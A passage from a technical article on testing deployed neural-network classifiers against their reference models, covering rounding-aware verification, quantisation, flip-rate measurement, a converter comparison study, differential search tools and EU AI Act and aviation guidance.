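A more practical option is to make the verifier allow for the rounding of one particular implementation. The proof then holds only for that implementation, so switching to Winograd's method or a 16-bit format would invalidate it or require a new analysis. Two newer works, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), also address the arithmetic used in deployment.

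Szász and colleagues do not offer a complete fix, but they state when interval bounds would be sound in practice. The deployed system must always add numbers in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Fixing the order can make some operations much slower, and *TAO* (2025) describes both the loss of performance and the engineering effort as significant.

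If the order of additions is unknown, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Simple rules, such as starting with the largest numbers, don't always find it. Szász and colleagues suspect the general problem is NP-hard, which would mean no known method solves it efficiently for long sums.

*TAO* avoids fixing the order by accepting small differences. It checks whether a computation was carried out honestly, allowing each type of operation its own tolerance for rounding. If two parties disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation. This keeps the fast kernels but does not prove robustness, because two results within the tolerance can still give different classes in a near tie. A chip-dependent backdoor would also pass the check, because each chip runs the altered model correctly.

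Quantisation offers another way out, because integer sums do not depend on the order of addition. Jia and Rinard describe a version that also works on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, every exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. When the hardware's error is at most $E$ and

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. With steps of 0.02 and 0.01, for example, the possible sums are 0.0002 apart, so any error below 0.0001 disappears.

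*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* reports that integer arithmetic can provide a guarantee against altered pictures with accuracy comparable to that of floating-point certified methods, while running four to five times as fast on ordinary processors and phones.

The proof applies only to the quantised network, whose decisions may differ from those of the 32-bit original. Even with exact sums, the proof must specify the requantisation rule, and the chip must follow it.

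## How to test a deployed classifier against its reference

Most deployed classifiers have no proof that covers their rounding errors, so engineers have to test them. A better test than the usual one runs the reference model and the deployed version on the same pictures and counts the flips, which are the pictures where their decisions differ. The usual test accepts the deployed version if its accuracy has hardly fallen, so it misses flips to wrong answers that are offset by flips to right ones. Counting flips needs no labels, so the test can include unlabelled pictures from the product's own cameras.

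### Building the test

The reference has to be a complete running system, because the weights alone don't determine the output. Engineers should also record the software version, number format, chip, batch size and number of processor threads. Rane's November 2026 study used PyTorch 2.11 on a CPU as its reference, in FP32, with one picture at a time. The medical study by Wang and colleagues used a single-GPU system as its reference and kept the weights, the input and the rule for choosing an answer the same in every comparison. That rule matters in INT8, where two classes can receive the same 8-bit score. If one program picks the first tied class and another picks the last, their answers differ even though their scores are identical.

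Both versions also need identical input tensors, the arrays of numbers that enter the network after decoding, resizing and scaling. If each version prepares its own pictures, a flipped prediction could come from the JPEG decoder instead of the arithmetic. Rane prepared every picture once and gave all the programs exactly the same 32-bit numbers. The product's own decoder and resizing code need a separate test in which only the preparation changes.

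Before looking at the deployed version, the tester should run the reference twice. The share of decisions that differ between the two runs is the noise floor. If it is 0.2%, a flip rate of 0.3% in the deployed version is weak evidence that deployment changed anything. Rane's reference produced bit-identical logits on both runs. Rane then processed 32 pictures at a time, used a single thread, installed a newer version of PyTorch, and switched to a GPU with TF32 turned off. None of these changes flipped a decision, so the noise floor was zero.

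The tester can then change one factor at a time, starting with the one that should matter least. Converting a network to a new file format in strict FP32 should flip almost none of its decisions, so more than a few flips at this stage suggest a fault, such as a pooling layer in the wrong mode. Switching to INT8 shows the effect of quantisation, and moving the same INT8 file to another chip shows the effect of the chip, as in Shin's tests. Changing one factor at a time also exposes unexpected defaults. TensorRT's default build, which allows TF32, flipped nine of MobileNetV3's decisions in Rane's study, while the strict FP32 build flipped none.

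Finally, the tester has to combine the factors, because their separate effects don't simply add up, as the combined test in *SysNoise* showed. Flip rates do obey one rule when each step starts from the version before it. Let A be the reference, B its INT8 version, and C the same INT8 file on another chip. If A and C disagree about a picture, B must disagree with at least one of them. Therefore

$$\text{flip}(A,C) \le \text{flip}(A,B) + \text{flip}(B,C).$$

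If each of two successive steps flips 4% of decisions, together they change at most 8%, or none if the second step reverses every flip from the first. This limit does not apply if the tester measures a new decoder and INT8 separately against the original, because the INT8 network may respond differently to the new decoder's images.

Testing every combination can take a long time, since four decoders, eleven resizing methods and three number formats already give 132. It makes sense to start with the combinations customers will use and then combine the most damaging variant of each factor as a stress test.

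### What each measure shows

Suppose that, out of $n$ labelled pictures, $a$ change from right to wrong, $b$ change from wrong to right, and $c$ change from one wrong class to another. Then

$$\text{accuracy change} = \frac{b-a}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{a+b+c}{n}.$$

Accuracy can't change by more than the flip rate. For Rane's INT8 version of ResNet-50 from the first section, $a$ was 114, $b$ was 102 and $c$ was about 104, so $b-a$ was −12.

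The same counts also give the precision of the measured accuracy change. Chance alone makes $b-a$ vary by about $\sqrt{a+b}$, which here is $\sqrt{216}$, or 14.7 pictures. The 95% interval therefore extends about 29 pictures either side of −12, or from −0.52 to +0.21 points. Rane got nearly the same interval, −0.51 to +0.22, by repeatedly resampling the pictures.

This precision depends on testing both versions on the same pictures. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate could differ by 1.25 points through chance alone if they were tested on separate sets of 7,854 pictures. Comparing the deployed version with a published accuracy figure is riskier still, because the two sets of test pictures may differ in difficulty. Shin found that testing on only part of ImageNet could inflate accuracy by almost ten points.

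| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change | Whether the deployed version is right as often as the reference | Flips that cancel |
| Flip rate | How many decisions change | Whether the new decisions are better or worse |
| Worst result over variants | How badly the least favourable tested system performs | Typical performance, and systems outside the test |
| Bit-level agreement | Whether two systems produce exactly the same numbers | Whether a difference affects any decision |

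The worst result depends on how many variants the tester tries, since adding a variant can only leave it unchanged or make it worse. The worst results from two studies are therefore not directly comparable if the studies used different numbers of decoders.

Bit-level agreement is the strictest measure, but even harmless rounding differences can cause a classifier to fail it. The largest difference in any logit is often more useful. Among Rane's strict FP32 conversions, the largest difference was 0.0045, so by the margin rule from the first section, only an image with a logit margin of 0.009 or less could change class.

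### Rane's comparison of four converters

Rane tested five trained networks that anyone can download. Four are image classifiers (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet-B0 and DeiT-tiny), and the fifth, DistilBERT, judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Rane converted them with ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, and two tools common on phones, ExecuTorch and LiteRT, following each tool's documented instructions. The study covers 116 combinations of network, software and settings.

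The 7,854 test pictures came from twenty ImageNet classes, ten easy to tell apart and ten similar, but the classifiers chose among all 1,000 classes. DistilBERT labelled 1,938 sentences. Rane preregistered the study by fixing the claims and the thresholds for judging them before the main runs, so that the results could not influence them.

All 34 strict FP32 conversions reproduced every decision, but the INT8 versions did not. The table shows the INT8 results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-tiny. Rane counted accuracy as preserved only if the whole 95% interval for the change in accuracy lay within one percentage point of zero. The last column shows how often two builds disagreed when they differed only in their 256 calibration images.

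| Network and converter | Flip rate | Accuracy change, points | Accuracy preserved | Disagreement between two calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | Yes | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50, ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | Yes | 1.73% |
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | Yes | 1.60% |
| ResNet-50, TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | No | 6.57% |
| DeiT-tiny, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | Yes | 4.16% |
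| DeiT-tiny, ONNX Runtime | 9.73% | −0.80 | No | 11.18% |

ONNX Runtime's version of DeiT-tiny missed the standard because its interval reached −1.31 points. The two mobile networks did far worse, with flip rates of 10% to 73% for MobileNetV3 and 17% to 98% for EfficientNet-B0. An ordinary accuracy test would catch all eight of those versions.

Rane had predicted that at least half of the INT8 image classifiers with preserved accuracy would flip more than 1% of decisions, and all four did. But the four results are less independent than they look, because three of the classifiers are versions of ResNet-50, and two of those came from ExecuTorch and LiteRT, which use similar kernels. These two versions each flipped roughly 190 pictures, and about 150 of those were the same. That is 32 times the overlap of about five pictures expected if their flips were unrelated.

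In DeiT-tiny, using different calibration images changed slightly more decisions than the conversion itself did. A flip rate therefore applies to one build rather than to the converter in general. A team that recalibrates a network should test it again, even if the weights and software stay the same.

#### Where margins predict the flips

Another preregistered claim was that, for every INT8 image classifier, a flipped picture would have a smaller probability margin than an unflipped one at least 85% of the time (see the section on quantisation for the link between flips and margins). ResNet-50 and DeiT-tiny reached 85% with every converter tested. EfficientNet-B0 never did, and MobileNetV3 ranged from 68% to 92%, depending on the converter.

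Rane had also predicted that any two converters would flip the same pictures at least three times as often as expected by chance. This prediction failed on the same two networks, partly because TensorRT's version of EfficientNet-B0 flipped 98% of all pictures. Its overlap with another version can therefore be at most 1/0.98, or 1.02, times the overlap expected by chance.

#### Limits of the study

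The study ran ExecuTorch and LiteRT on ordinary computer processors instead of phones, whose kernels may round differently. Rane converted models for Core ML, Apple's system, but could not run them. The study used default settings, and more careful tuning would probably reduce the number of flips, but Rane expects higher flip rates across all 1,000 classes than on these twenty. Two calibration sets per recipe are too few to estimate an average.

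Rane found five defects in the converters. Two of them caused an error only when the program loaded the converted file, so a test has to run the converted network, not just create it. LiteRT's INT8 versions return their scores as 8-bit codes. An app that reads these codes as ordinary scores still gets the correct top class, because the codes keep the same order, but any threshold on the score will be wrong.

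### A probe set of near ties

Flips concentrate on near ties, so a small test can be sensitive if it contains many near ties. Rane set aside 2,000 training pictures, ran the reference model on them, and kept the 200 with the smallest probability margins as a probe set. Rane chose these before converting anything, so the choice could not favour one converter. The rule was to raise an alarm if any of the 200 decisions changed.

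LiteRT's INT8 version of ResNet-50 flipped the decision on 51 of these pictures, compared with 10 of 200 chosen at random. The probe set detected all 40 converted image classifiers that had flipped at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test, while random pictures missed two. For the language model, it detected all six such versions, while random sentences detected four. It raised no false alarms for strict FP32 conversions. It also ranked the converted image classifiers in almost the same order as the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

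Random pictures did nearly as well as the probe set of near ties because most faulty versions flipped several per cent of decisions. If a version flips 2.4% of decisions, the chance that 200 random pictures include no flip is below 1%, but at 0.5% it is 37%. If near ties are ten times as likely to flip, 5% of them flip at that lower rate, and the chance that 200 near ties include no flip is about one in 28,000. The probe set therefore helps most with versions that differ only slightly from the reference.

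The perfect score for image classifiers is less certain than 40 independent successes would be, because the versions tested came from only four networks. The false-alarm test was also easy, because a version that flips no decisions on 7,854 pictures is unlikely to flip any on 200 others. The FP16 and TF32 versions of the image classifiers, which flipped between 0.01% and 0.33% of decisions, were not counted as versions to catch or as possible false alarms. A single flipped probe is therefore a reason to run the full test rather than reject the version.

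A probe set exaggerates the flip rate by design, so it can't replace a test on ordinary pictures. It is also specific to one reference model, because a retrained network has different near ties. It would probably miss a chip-dependent backdoor, since the attacker's chosen picture is unlikely to be among its 200 pictures.

### How much zero flips can prove

Finding no flips doesn't mean that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the pictures are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

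$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Pictures tested, with no flips | Upper limit on the flip rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 7,854 | 0.04% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For Rane's strict FP32 conversions, the limit on the flip rate is 0.04% for each image classifier and 0.15% for DistilBERT. Within that limit, an app that classifies a million pictures a day could still flip almost 400 of them. Running 27 FP32 conversions on the same pictures doesn't lower the limit for any one conversion, because the test still contains only 7,854 different pictures.

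The formula assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of those the product will receive. Frames from one video are nearly identical, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand separate photographs. The result also does not apply to a new camera or a new set of classes.

### Searching for disagreements

Testing on ordinary images shows how often two versions of a classifier disagree, but not whether a small change to a particular image would make them disagree. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) searches for such changes with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selecting, combining and randomly altering them.

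The search starts from a picture that both versions label the same way and makes 1,000 noisy copies. It scores each copy by the gap between the two highest logits and favours the copies with the smallest gaps. It then mixes pixels from these copies, changes some at random, and repeats until one version changes its label and the other does not. The search uses the networks' scores but not their weights. If a phone does not expose its scores, the search can use the reference model's scores alone.

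The researchers tried this on two small networks for handwritten digits, LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, and on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network. They converted each with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML and searched around 100 pictures for up to three minutes each. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the search found a disagreement.

| Network | TensorFlow Lite, not quantised | TensorFlow Lite, 8-bit | Core ML, not quantised | Core ML, 8-bit |
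|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 15 | 98 | 89 | 90 |
| LeNet-5 | 18 | 99 | 85 | 90 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The disagreements without quantisation are consistent with Rane's 34 perfect conversions, because a search can reduce the margin until a tiny rounding difference decides the label, and ordinary pictures seldom have margins that small. In another experiment, the search succeeded on 82% to 95% of pictures when only 1% of a network's weights were reduced from 32 to 16 bits. Xie and colleagues suggest that the high figures for Core ML may also come from a difference in precision between Apple's system and the original one.

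*TensorFuzz* (2018) compares the two approaches on a single network. The network's 32-bit and 16-bit versions agreed on all 10,000 test digits, so the natural flip rate was probably below 0.03%. A guided search that could change each pixel value by up to 0.4 then found disagreements near 70% of the digits tried. The same number of random changes produced no new disagreements.

This kind of success rate depends on the search method as well as the classifier. When Xie and colleagues ran *TensorFuzz* for two minutes per picture on their own 16-bit networks, it succeeded on 0%, 2% and 40% of pictures, while *DiffChaser* succeeded on all of them.

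In *DiverGet*, Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022) object that two versions with different precision will inevitably disagree on some pictures, so finding one such picture reveals little. Their own search uses distortions that could occur naturally and should not change the correct label. It also records the share of distorted pictures on which the versions disagree, so engineers can compare quantisation methods.

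The method's success rate averaged four times that of *DiffChaser* on images that record hundreds of narrow bands of light, such as those some drones take. The share of disagreements it finds is not the flip rate in everyday use, because the search favours distortions that separate the two versions. The method is mainly useful for debugging, because it shows engineers which distortions cause problems.

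### What attack suites can miss

Standard attack suites such as AutoAttack search for pictures that one network misclassifies, without comparing it with another version. Xie and colleagues point out that a picture from *DiffChaser* is also an adversarial example for the version that misclassifies it. But many adversarial examples fool both versions, so they provide no information about the conversion. If the reference and the INT8 version both have almost no accuracy under attack, their attack scores will look the same even if 4% of ordinary decisions have flipped.

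Comparing a deployed classifier with its reference does not show whether it is safe from attack, because even a perfect conversion keeps the reference model's faults, including its adversarial examples. A product that faces attackers therefore needs adversarial testing as well as the comparison. The attacks should run against the deployed version and include methods that need no gradients, since gradient masking can make gradient-based attacks fail on a model that is still vulnerable. Passing both tests does not prove robustness, which only the certified bounds in the previous section can do.

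### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attempts to alter a system's behaviour and mentions adversarial examples. Implementation noise mostly falls under the requirement on errors and faults, though a rounding error that someone caused deliberately would also be a cybersecurity problem.

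*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial causes, which can affect the model, its input or its training data. According to the paper, work on non-adversarial robustness often deals with changes in the data. A team with the same focus might test its classifier on foggy and blurred pictures but never compare the INT8 version with the original.

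Article 15 sets no maximum flip rate and prescribes no particular test. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and a company that follows the official ones is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

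The delay was one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some kinds of biometric identification and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the dates, also states that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected.

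The distinction between faults and attacks matters more under the new law. It lets some systems satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting conditions in another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This provision does not cover the requirement on errors and faults, so a company could use it for adversarial examples but would still have to show separately that its system is resilient to conversion errors.

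### Aviation guidance

Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to the products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the different areas of aviation.

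Earlier machine-learning guidance from EASA covers the step from a trained network to a deployed one. It has separate sections on checking the learning process, implementing the trained model, and verifying the inference model, which is the version that runs on the target equipment. The converted version therefore needs its own verification, even if the trained network tested well.

In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA explains that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully in written requirements, as they would for conventional software. Such systems may also be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating conditions, so the agency considers it important to assure them throughout their life. Even a routine rebuild of a quantised classifier with new calibration images could be such an update.
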